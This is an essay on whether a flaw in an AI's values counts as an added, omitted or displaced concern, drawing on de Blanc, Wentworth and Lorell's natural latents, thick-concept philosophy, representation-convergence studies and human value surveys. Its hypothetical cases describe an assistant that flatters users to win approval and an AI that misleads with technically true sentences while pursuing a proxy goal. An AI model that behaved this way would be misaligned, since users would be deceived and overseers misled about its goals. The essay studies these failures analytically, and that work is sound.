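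"Displaced" describes this error better than either of the other labels. The two concepts share one kind of outcome, and each also applies to one kind that the other leaves out. The frequencies affect only the size of the overlap. Of the outcomes to which at least one concept applies, both apply to 49 out of 51 in training and 15 out of 95 later. The assistant has only one concern, which accounts for both its inclusion of approved but unhelpful replies and its exclusion of helpful but unwelcome ones. Describing these as an addition and an omission would therefore count groups of outcomes rather than concerns.

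The observer can give this description because they have both concepts and can list all four kinds of outcome. An observer with no concept of approval could notice that the assistant had stopped being helpful but could not say what its concern had shifted towards.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

A translator could compare how two models work as wholes instead of matching their concepts one by one. De Blanc took this approach to the corridor that the agent had believed had four positions but that actually had five.

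In his method, each model has a finite number of hidden states. Probabilities describe how the agent's actions move it between states and which observations each state produces. The agent keeps the same actions and observations when it changes models, which gives some basis for relating the two models.

De Blanc looks for a map, φ, that takes each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utility function, U, over the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them. To find φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse.

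De Blanc wants a pair of maps that lets each model closely reproduce the other's predictions. The map φ translates a state in the new model into the old one, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates that prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action, where T₀ and T₁ are the probabilities of moving between states in the old and new models. The translated states should also lead to the right observations, and both tests should work in the opposite direction.

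He adds up the mismatches, measuring each by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program starts with random maps and makes small changes that lower the total until no small change can lower it further.

De Blanc observes that in the corridor, translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the two ends, but by his own figures the middle position of the five, which φ splits between two old ones, comes back as itself only about 28 per cent of the time and otherwise almost always as one of its neighbours. A concern for the ends would therefore be preserved much better than a concern for the middle.

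The method does not always give a unique answer. De Blanc's program settled on several translations, none of which a small change could improve, and he reported the best from ten runs. A more thorough search might find the best translation overall, but sometimes more than one is equally good. Suppose an agent's old model contains two dark rooms that look identical, its only action takes it from one to the other, and the new model has the same structure. (This example is not de Blanc's.) We could match the first old room with either new room, and both translations would reproduce every prediction. Labels on the rooms can't decide between them, because de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models.

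If the agent's goal was to be in the first room, one translation preserves that goal and the other changes it to being in the room next door. An observer who used the first translation would find nothing wrong with an agent that stayed in the first room of the new model, while an observer who used the second would conclude that the agent wanted the wrong thing. The structure of the two models could not settle their disagreement.

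De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind and needs too much computation for large ones. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining an agent's goal in terms of what it observes, since the possible observations don't change with the model. He rejects this because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those effects.

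### Values about things that may not exist

Human values raise the same difficulty, because people also care about things they don't directly observe. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth represents a person as an agent with a model of the world and a utility function. Most of the variables in the model, such as trees or another person's happiness, are latent, meaning the person infers them from what she sees and hears.

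Wentworth argues that people's values are functions of these latent variables. People want others to be happy, not just to seem happy, so their values can't be functions of what they observe or of their own estimates. People also had values before anyone knew about quantum fields, so the inputs can't be complete physical descriptions of the world either. That leaves the variables in a person's own model, some of which may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

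An AI trying to help such a person may make wrong predictions if it uses her model of the world, but if it uses a better model, the inputs to her utility function may not exist in it. Studying her choices won't fully solve the problem, because they depend on her estimates and reveal nothing about things they can't affect. For example, she may value the happiness of people she will never meet but never have a chance to show it.

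Asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds may also mislead the AI. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people such pictures, a few with news reports of mass graves. People rank those worlds low, but they don't notice the killings in worlds where nobody reported them. The AI may conclude that they prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. "People died" and "people saw reports of deaths" are also concepts that only partly overlap, but they may have matched well in everything the AI learned from.

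Concern for the ghosts' happiness is harder to classify. To test for it, we need two outcomes that differ only in how happy the ghosts are, and the AI's model contains no such pair. Saying that the AI omits the concern would be misleading, because it implies that a better AI would have it. Calling the concern "displaced" is no better, because there is nothing for an AI concern to overlap with.

Much then depends on what the person would want if she learned that there were no ghosts. She might drop the concern, or she might decide that she had really cared about respect for the dead. In that case she would have made the translation herself, and an AI indifferent to the dead would be omitting a concern after all.

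An AI might also have a concept with no human counterpart. Wentworth remarks that even the idea of genetic engineering might not have fit into premodern thinkers' world-models. An AI with a preference about something equally foreign to us would count as having an added concern. This classification requires the same caution as with split concepts, because people's inability to think about something does not mean they are indifferent to it.

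Many concepts are easier to translate than "ghost". Trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different model would recognise it, because examining one tree yields information about others. If a human value depends on trees, the AI can therefore look for this pattern, but that leaves the question of when such patterns guarantee a translation.

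### Whether "cruel" has a pattern behind it

Philosophers call words such as "good" and "wrong" thin because they evaluate something without describing it much. Thick concepts, such as "kind", "tactful" and "cruel", do both (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). Someone without a moral outlook may be unable to see what cruel acts have in common. If so, an AI without that outlook might have no concept that matches "cruel", even though cruel acts exist.

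The argument for this comes from a 1981 paper by the philosopher John McDowell, and Blomberg (2007) reconstructs it in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*. McDowell was attacking a form of non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe moral facts. On this form of the view, someone who calls an act cruel is responding to an ordinary feature of the act and also has a negative attitude towards it. If that were right, an outsider could learn to detect the feature without understanding the attitude, and could then predict which new acts people would call cruel. McDowell doubted that this was always possible, because there might be no way to group cruel acts together in purely descriptive terms.

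Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes several examples about cruelty from the philosopher Margaret Little. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. An AI that replaced the concept of cruelty with that of inflicting physical pain would rightly object to kicking the dog, but it would also object to the spinal tap and would not object to the forgotten invitation. Its concern would be displaced, because it would cover some acts that aren't cruel and leave out some that are.

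McDowell thought an outsider would need to make sense of the community's values, but his argument does not imply that the outsider has to share them. An AI trained on human writing has plenty of material for making sense of human values. If it succeeded, it could apply the word "cruel" correctly without caring about cruelty, and that concern would then be an omitted value in the ordinary sense. The argument is therefore a problem for the classification mainly when an AI describes the world in terms that do not depend on human evaluation.

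Some of McDowell's opponents reject his premise. R. M. Hare thought he could predict whom others would call kind, without valuing kindness himself, by relying on resemblances to people they already called kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes the qualities people call kind have something descriptive in common, which is what McDowell questions. Simon Blackburn accepts that "funny" and "gross" may have no descriptive pattern behind them, but thinks "cruel" and "courageous" do.

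The main reply is that descriptions may never capture "cruel", but that this has little to do with values. Väyrynen argues that the same is true of many words. "Painful" is not an evaluative word, he says, but it seems impossible to specify what it applies to without using the concept of pain. Philosophers have struggled even to define "horse" and "red" in other terms. Some concepts in biology are similar, because a structure can keep its role in development while its underlying genes and cells change. On this account, McDowell's examples show only that we may not be able to define "cruel" without using the concept of cruelty.

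Väyrynen adds that he has seen no direct argument that evaluative words lack a descriptive pattern. The strongest conclusion he has found anyone explicitly defending is that, for all we know, they lack one. Believing that they lack one also has drawbacks. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that those who think thick concepts cannot be reduced to descriptions plus attitudes must believe this, and that it commits them to radical forms of holism and particularism. Holism is the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. Particularists doubt that morality consists of general principles.

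Holism would be a problem for the classification whatever the AI's concepts were like. Refusing to share chocolate with a child might be cruel, or it might be kind if the aim was to protect her teeth, and sharing might be kinder still if someone had just hurt her feelings. If moral features generally work like this, there is no single answer to whether people care about a feature "other things equal", because whether they care, and whether they favor or oppose it, depends on what the other things are.

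If Väyrynen is right, learning "cruel" is much the same task for an AI as learning "horse", which people learn from examples without a definition. Jonathan Dancy, whom Blomberg cites, argued in 1998 that connectionist models (networks of simple connected units) show how an agent could possibly master a concept with no descriptive pattern behind it. That is encouraging for translation, but the AI may still have learned a different concept from its teachers, because two learners can agree on every example so far and disagree about the next one.

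### Slightly distorted honesty

Carlsmith's "schmonesty" is an error of this kind. He also imagines AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly distorted concepts of all three. He worries that the usual paperclip example makes it too easy to assume that any error in an AI's values will be disastrous. He finds it much less clear how hard an AI with these distorted concepts would have to pursue its goals before its behaviour diverged radically from that of an AI with the right ones.

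Carlsmith doesn't specify the distortion, so suppose the AI's version of honesty is never writing a sentence that a fact-checker would mark as false. This could match honesty almost perfectly in training. But when the user asks about her restaurant, the AI might tell her that three restaurants on her street are thriving and leave out the nine that have closed. Every sentence would be true, but she would come away with a false impression. The same AI might refuse to call a thunderstorm "lovely weather" as a joke, even though the joke would deceive nobody.

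"Displaced" best describes the AI's concept, which leaves out part of what honesty forbids and also forbids some things that honesty allows. The AI reliably avoids outright lies, so it does not simply lack honesty. But it is willing to mislead people, so it does not have honesty plus something else either.

A slightly distorted concept of helpfulness could also go wrong in both directions. An AI that understood helping as completing whatever task the user set would write a persuasive loan application for the doomed restaurant and mention the flaw in the plan only if she asked.

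The label a developer gives such an error may depend on which cases come up first. A developer who had seen only the misleading answer about restaurants would probably report that the AI lacked a concern for the impressions it leaves. One who had seen only its refusal to joke about the weather would probably describe the same concept as an extra scruple about literal truth.

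## Whether the world favours one set of concepts

The world may have a structure that some concepts fit better than others, and capable minds may tend to arrive at those concepts. If so, people could use them to classify a flaw in an AI's values as an addition or an omission, whatever concepts they or the AI had started with. The classification would not have to depend on which cases a developer saw first.

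### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its best-known form in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Any collection of things, however miscellaneous, shares a property that nothing else has, if only the property of belonging to that collection. Lewis thought that a small minority of properties are natural, and that things resemble each other when they share one. Two electrons are alike because they have the same charge. A green emerald examined before Goodman's time T and a blue one not examined by then are both grue, but that doesn't make them alike in colour.

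This suggests a reply to Goodman and Miller. Being green makes things resemble each other and being grue does not, so the world favours "green" over "grue". It could favour "rainy" over "Minnesotan" in the same way.

Lewis also used naturalness to explain what makes it true that a person has certain beliefs and desires. Her behaviour always fits some bizarre interpretations as well as the sensible one, and he thought the right interpretation depends partly on how natural the properties in it are. The flattering assistant raises the same problem, because four descriptions of its values fit everything it does. On a view like Lewis's, the true description would be the one whose features are most natural.

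Lewis gives a reason to think that one list of concepts could be right, but not much help in finding it. His perfectly natural properties are ones like mass and charge, which physics tries to discover, and the user's pleasure and long-run prospects are nothing like those. He allowed that naturalness comes in degrees, and later suggested that a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. But nobody can write out a definition of pleasure in terms of mass and charge, so we can't compare its length with that of a definition of "how things are going for her overall".

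### When translation has to be possible

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach the problem through translation. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, but whose models may explain the data with completely different latent variables. Alice wants to know when her latent is sure to be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

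The first condition is mediation. A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent's value is known. For example, early rolls of a biased die are evidence about later rolls only because all the rolls reflect the bias, so somebody who already knew the bias would learn nothing more about the later rolls from the early ones. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate.

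The second condition is redundancy, which holds if either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine the latent. If X₁ and X₂ are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, either one might be enough to tell the bicycle's colour.

Their main theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. They prove it with diagrams, but the exact case has a short argument. Let M be the mediator and R the redundant latent. When M is held at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything Alice calculates from X₁ is independent of anything she calculates from X₂. She can calculate R from either, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can't always agree unless both are constant. R therefore has a single value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

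A natural latent satisfies both conditions. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any latent Bob uses determines it. If Bob's is natural too, each determines the other, and the translation between them is one to one.

No other latent has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

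Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. When a gas in a closed container is at equilibrium, measuring any moderately large chunk of it gives a very precise estimate of the temperature of the whole. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk is roughly independent of the motion in another chunk far enough away. If an alien physicist's model accounted for everything the chunks have in common, its latents would determine the temperature, even if she had no word for it.

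Real cases fit the theorem only approximately, as a coin example shows. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. She starts out thinking every bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. After Carol sees the second batch, her remaining uncertainty about the first majority averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

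The translation in this example works in only one direction. Someone who knows that heads came up more often can't tell whether the coin lands heads 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

### What the guarantee does for human values

Natural latents help with concepts that merge, split or overlap, but they do not by themselves determine a basis. If the user's pleasure and prospects, (a, b), together form a natural latent, so do s and d, because each pair determines the other. Under the theorem, all four lists that led to different verdicts on the assistant count as the same latent.

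How the data are divided could still favour one list. Suppose the user's pleasure shows in her face and her voice, which have nothing else in common, while her prospects show in her bank balance and her landlord's letters. Her pleasure is then a natural latent over the first two observations, and her prospects are a natural latent over the second two. No pair of these observations picks out s, which is how things go for her overall. This favours the list (a, b), on which the assistant omits a concern. But suppose two of her friends each form a view of how she is doing overall, and their views have only that in common. Then s is the natural latent over what the friends report. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide the data, but in this example the division determines which list is favoured.

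A different measure of naturalness can favour a different list. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that human concepts change. Greek astronomers once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, which turned out to be one object, Venus. Pluto no longer counts as a planet. Hu treats a division of experience into parts as more natural when the parts share less information. He measures this overlap by the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately rather than as a whole.

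We can apply this to the assistant, although Hu does not. Suppose that a and b are jointly normally distributed with equal spread and a correlation of 0.9, as they might be where pleasing replies are usually helpful. Describing a and b separately then repeats about 1.2 bits per outcome, since each largely predicts the other. Describing s and d separately repeats nothing, because they are independent. By this measure (s, d) is the better list, and on that list the assistant has an added concern. So two reasonable accounts of what makes concepts natural can lead to opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

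Wentworth and Lorell's other conditions may also fail between people and an advanced AI. People and the AI must make the same predictions about the data in question, although they can disagree about everything else. They might well agree about thermometer readings, but they are less likely to agree about what a loan will do to a family, and people would consult the AI partly because it predicts such things better. Wentworth and Lorell note that even where a translation must exist, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

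Some of the concepts that matter most to human values seem to meet the conditions only in part. Novelty is one example. Someone's memory of past meals and her order history would each usually show whether a dish is new to her, so novelty is roughly redundant. But it does not mediate between the two records, because they share far more information than whether the dish is new. By the theorem, a model that explained everything they share would still determine whether the dish was new.

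But "new" here means new by human standards of sameness. Those standards may be close to a natural latent over human behaviour, since they can be inferred from one person's yawns or another's complaints. The narrower standard of Yudkowsky's aliens could be inferred just as clearly from their behaviour. An AI could learn both standards, and nothing in the structure of the world would make the human one correct.

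Consent meets this condition less well. A patient's signed form and her conversation with the surgeon usually support the same conclusion about whether she consented to an operation. They can support different conclusions when a relative pressed her to sign or when she misunderstood the risks, which are the cases where people most need the concept. A latent that anyone could read off either the form or the conversation would be closer to "agreed on paper" than to consent.

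In the case of help, the conditions may even favour the wrong concept, which is the user's approval. Her thanks and her bank balance a year later are both evidence of whether the assistant helped her, but neither is conclusive, and they conflict when the assistant flatters her. Her approval shows in her thanks, in the rating she gives and in her coming back the next day, and any one of these would usually be enough to reveal it. Approval is therefore closer to a natural latent than help is in the data an assistant is likely to see. An AI that adopted the concepts its data favoured might well learn approval instead of help.

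### Whether neural networks converge

Whether real systems arrive at the same concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell cite the similarity between neural networks as evidence that convergence is common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues make that claim most fully in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reason that few representations serve many tasks well, and that larger networks are better at finding them and tend to learn simple ones.

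Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed better on a range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented as most similar, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar. They scored each pair of models by the average share of the ten that matched. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, where the maximum is 1 and chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

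"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consent and honesty are also hard to show in a picture, so models' agreement about pictures and captions is weak evidence about those concepts.

Later work supports a narrower kind of convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions to measure the score expected by chance. After this correction, across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and one standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The models became more alike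 in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, two models may both pick a car as the nearest neighbour of another car because there is nothing closer. With millions to choose from, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model may pick a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

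Richer captions did not close the gap. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement among vision models on a measure dominated by broad categories, but 51 to 58 per cent on one that counts the full ordering of similarities. Koepke and colleagues also found that, when ability is measured by reasoning benchmarks, recent language models no longer follow the trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

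In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) partly defend the trend. Across 21 language models, they found a correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and agreement with a vision model. It was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Agreement scores for the best pairs of vision and language models were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for pairs of the same kind. But they used collections of 1,024 items, so they do not answer the objection that agreement disappears at a finer scale.

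That objection matters here because the hardest errors to classify are fine-grained. Networks that all represent honesty and fraud as far apart could still differ in how far apart they represent honesty and Carlsmith's schmonesty.

Other researchers have asked whether the similarity extends to what models do with their representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models resemble each other mainly in how they process inputs, and less in the reasoning that follows. On one measure, untrained models with random weights resembled each other more (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). This comparison may be unreliable, because the measure belongs to a family that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by size. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) suggests that the similarity does extend to use. It compares the directions inside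 vision and language models that make a given word or label more likely, and finds that they mostly match after a rotation. Rotating a word's direction from a text-only model and adding it to part of an image's representation changed which object a vision-language model reported there. This comes closer to showing how models use concepts, though naming an object is very different from pursuing a goal.

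Similarity between models would not show why they are similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to. People took the photographs and wrote the text that these models learned from. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that what vision and language models share also reflects subtle distinctions that people make. That result would be unsurprising if the models had learned human concepts from human data, even if the world favoured no particular set of concepts. It should still help with translating between human and AI concepts, at least for systems that learn mainly from such data.

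### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, is a useful comparison because it learned by playing against itself rather than from human games. Earlier researchers had found human chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not have in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring several lines of play and selecting one. Schut and colleagues searched for a direction in the network's internal activity that scored the selected line above the rejected ones at each step, and treated this direction as a concept behind the choice. They kept a concept only if studying examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts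 because the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games did not consistently explain them better than its activity on human games.

They also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. The raw positions varied in about the same number of independent ways, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. In a late layer of the network, the figures were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for humans, so AlphaZero's games may involve something that human games do not.

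Four top grandmasters then studied examples of the remaining concepts, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, where most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue on the king's side of the board, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero has fewer prior assumptions than people about which concepts are relevant in a given position.

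So a system trained without human examples can have useful concepts that experts lack, and experts can learn some of them. The study cannot show that people could learn all of them, because it kept only concepts that could be taught to another network. The 97.6 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is alien, because many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar ideas or have applied to only one position.

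AlphaZero's new concepts are also not new values. Its goal is to win, like that of its human opponents, and it regroups its pieces to do so.

### Understanding human concepts without using them for goals

The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* supposed that human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's. People who find this implausible point out that an advanced AI would have to understand human concepts to talk to people at all. Physicists who know quantum mechanics can still answer a school question about a falling ball. If someone told the AI to improve her company in a way she would accept after long deliberation, it could work out what people mean by "company" and "accept" and follow the instruction using those meanings.

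Defenders of the thought experiment reply by describing an AI that models everything as quantum fields. It could hold a conversation by predicting which sounds from its speaker would lead to which results. It could pass an exam by predicting what the examiner would mark as correct, without using the concepts in the question. Its model would contain human concepts only in the sense that it contained simulated humans. Training would not reward the AI for planning in those concepts if the simulation predicted better, and its goal would be stated in its own terms.

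No real system could run that simulation, and even some who use the example do not expect AI to turn out that way. Limited computing power is a reason to expect AI to have more familiar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with little spare capacity will often represent natural latents, because they are the smallest summaries that still explain how the data are related.

But the objection does not depend on quantum fields. An AI can predict how people would judge an outcome without wanting outcomes that they would judge well. A man may know that his neighbour would be delighted to receive $10,000 without wanting to give it. Training rewards an AI for matching human judgements when people are there to give them. When nobody is present, or the situation is too complicated for anyone to assess, the AI's behaviour depends on whatever stood for "what a human would accept" in its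 goal, which could be a proxy goal.

Sceptics answer that this is the ordinary problem of generalising beyond the training data, and that better methods may solve it or people could stay involved. The defenders reply that the AI may generalise well enough to get every prediction right and still pursue the wrong thing. The defenders seem to be right on this point.

Convergence between AI systems would not settle the question either. Some people in this debate expect very powerful AIs to arrive at concepts that are similar to each other's but different from ours. Even if AIs and people came to share a set of natural concepts, an AI's goal could combine them in a way that no single human value does. The AI that never writes a sentence a fact-checker would mark as false has a displaced concern even if it understands honesty as well as anyone and people can describe its goal exactly in concepts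 they share with it.

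## Whether human values come as a fixed list

An observer might be able to classify an AI's errors without knowing which concepts fit the world best. Omissions are missing human concerns, so the observer could take a list of human values and count as omitted any item that made no difference to the AI. This works only if human values form a list with definite items, and people who have drawn up such lists disagree about what the items are.

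### Counting the items

Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, truth, beauty, freedom, "adventure and novelty" and a good reputation. The list has 18 groups separated by semicolons, and some groups contain several terms. Love, friendship and cooperation are in one group, so an AI that valued cooperation but not love would lack one item if we count terms and none if we count groups.

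Yudkowsky argues that the values on the list do not reduce to one another. People are often happier when they are freer, so a weak AI that cared only about happiness might give them a little more freedom. A powerful one would look for more effective ways to produce happiness, and might fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. If people would object that those brains were not free, then they value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

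That is a good reason to think the list has more than one item, but it doesn't show where one item ends and the next begins. Yudkowsky's main claim is that it takes a great deal of information to specify what people value, which can be true however the list is divided.

Psychologists have looked for divisions between values by surveying people. The best-known result is Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes these values as a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and distant ones tend to conflict. In one standard questionnaire, which *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used to test chatbots, respondents read 40 short descriptions of people and rate how similar they are to each.

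Schwartz also grouped the ten values into four broader ones. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19, because they saw values as a continuum that researchers can divide in several ways. *ValueBench* (2024) mentions further divisions into 20 and 54.

The number of values an AI lacks depends on how finely the list divides them. Universalism, in the list of ten, covers concern for all people and for nature. The list of nineteen replaces it with justice for everyone, protection of nature and tolerance. Suppose an AI is loyal to the people it works with but has none of these wider concerns. It lacks one of the ten values and three of the nineteen. It lacks none of the four broad values, because the one that contains universalism also contains benevolence, which the AI has.

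Frankena's list leads to different verdicts again, partly because he listed what people consider good in itself, while Schwartz sorted the motives that guide their lives. An assistant that cared about its user's pleasure but not about whether she believed the truth would lack an item on Frankena's list. Truth is not one of Schwartz's ten values, so on his list the same assistant would probably count as having weak or distorted benevolence.

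A single survey question can fall under more than one value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* used five language models to label the questions of the World Values Survey with Schwartz's ten values. All five put a question about the importance of friends under both stimulation and conformity, which lie in opposed parts of Schwartz's circle of values. Under that labelling, an AI that didn't care about friends would score lower on both values, even though it lacked only one concern.

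### Turning the axes

Researchers usually use factor analysis to try to decide statistically where one value ends and another begins. It starts from the correlations between people's answers and looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that would explain them. A question's loading on a factor measures how strongly the answers reflect that factor. If there are two factors and they are uncorrelated, the correlation between the answers to two questions should equal the product of the questions' loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second.

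The invented example below has two factors and four questions, each about how important something is to the respondent. The last two columns describe the same answers with both axes rotated by about 37 degrees.

| How important is it to you to... | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, turned | Factor 2, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help your friends | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| treat strangers fairly | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
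| make your own decisions | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| have an exciting life | −0.48 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

On the original axes, the correlation between helping friends and treating strangers fairly is 0.80 × 0.64 + 0.00 × 0.48, or about 0.51. On the turned axes it is 0.64 × 0.80 − 0.48 × 0.00, which is the same. The other five correlations are also the same on both pairs, so no survey of these four questions could provide evidence for one pair of axes over the other.

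A psychologist who used the original axes might call the factors "friendship" and "independence", after the questions that load on only one of them. On the turned axes, the natural names would be "fairness" and "excitement". Now suppose an AI's answers put it one standard deviation above the human average on friendship and exactly at the average on independence. On the turned axes, the same answers put it 0.8 above average on fairness and 0.6 below average on excitement. The first report mentions no shortfall and the second does. (A score of zero here means an average amount of a trait, so even that would not show that a concern was absent.)

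Researchers have rules for choosing axes. With the most common, varimax, they aim to find factors on which each question loads either strongly or hardly at all. In this example, varimax puts the axes halfway between the two pairs. Friends and strangers then both load 0.76 on the first factor, decisions and excitement both load 0.76 on the second, and every other loading is 0.25 in size. On these axes, the AI is 0.32 below average on the second factor.

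Varimax makes factors easier to name, and when questions fall into separate clusters, it finds them. But the clusters depend partly on what the researchers asked. Adding several more questions about excitement would pull an axis towards excitement, even though nobody's values had changed. If ten values were evenly spaced around Schwartz's circle and the two factors accounted for each equally well, every position of the axes would get the same varimax score, so varimax couldn't choose between them.

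Some results of factor analysis don't depend on the choice of axes. The data can show that two factors are enough to explain the answers, that people who value excitement tend to care less about helping friends, and that an AI's answers differ from most people's. But to say which value the AI lacks, researchers have to choose the axes, and they usually choose ones that make the results easy to interpret.

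### Whether boredom is a value of its own

Philosophical argument might separate one value from another better than statistics can. Yudkowsky's hypothetical mind without boredom is a good test of this, because he describes it as lacking exactly one value. His readers have disputed for years whether boredom is a separate value.

Some critics argue that any capable agent would get bored. Whatever its goal, an agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better ways to reach it, so it has a reason to explore. On this view, boredom signals that nearby opportunities have run out. One critic adds that fruit flies and coast guards use the same mathematically efficient search pattern, and expects a superintelligent AI to have a better version of boredom than people do.

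Yudkowsky had already replied to this in *In Praise of Boredom*. He argued that an AI that wanted paperclips would look for better ways to make them only while searching helped it make more, and would then repeat the best method it had found. He thinks people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, even though evolution may have given them that desire because exploring was useful.

The critics answer that the search might never end, because some mathematical problems that could bear on making paperclips have no general solution. Their opponents point to chess endgames that computers have solved completely, where perfect play consists of baffling moves with no visible strategy. In many games, good strategies become less varied as players approach perfection. An agent can also ignore a problem it doesn't need to solve.

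Another objection is that boredom serves other human values by pushing people to find useful work, show what they can do and meet one another. Those who consider boredom a motive in its own right compare it to the fear of heights. That fear keeps people alive, but people don't acquire it by working out that falling would interfere with their plans, and they would feel it even where heights posed no danger. Boredom likewise feels bad in itself, regardless of its uses.

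Whether the mind Yudkowsky describes omits a human value depends on why people value novelty. If they value it for its own sake, the mind omits one value. If they want it only as a way of finding something better, a mind that has finished searching and repeats the best experience omits nothing, and people who understood the situation would not object. If the desire for novelty comes from several other values, such as learning and friendship, removing it means removing or changing those too, and the mind lacks more than one value.

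People's behaviour so far doesn't easily show which of these accounts is right. As long as there might be something better to find, people will explore whether they value novelty as a means or as an end. Their choices would differ only once there was nothing better left to find, and few people have ever been in that position.

The case for a motive in its own right seems stronger to me than the alternatives, because a desire's usefulness explains why people have it but doesn't show that they would give it up once it stopped being useful.

 

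Even so, boredom need not count as exactly one item. Boredom and curiosity may be the same drive, in which case a mind without it would be missing two items from a list that included both. Novelty may also belong on some people's lists and not on others', since some people happily play the same racing game thousands of times while others want a new story every time.

### Giving the questionnaires to language models

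Researchers often ignore these difficulties and give an AI a questionnaire designed for people. A low score on benevolence is evidence of an omitted concern only if the questions measure the same thing in AIs as in people, which psychologists call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains how to test for it. Researchers fit the same factor model to both groups' answers and check whether the loadings match. Stricter versions also require the groups to have the same baseline answers and amount of noise.

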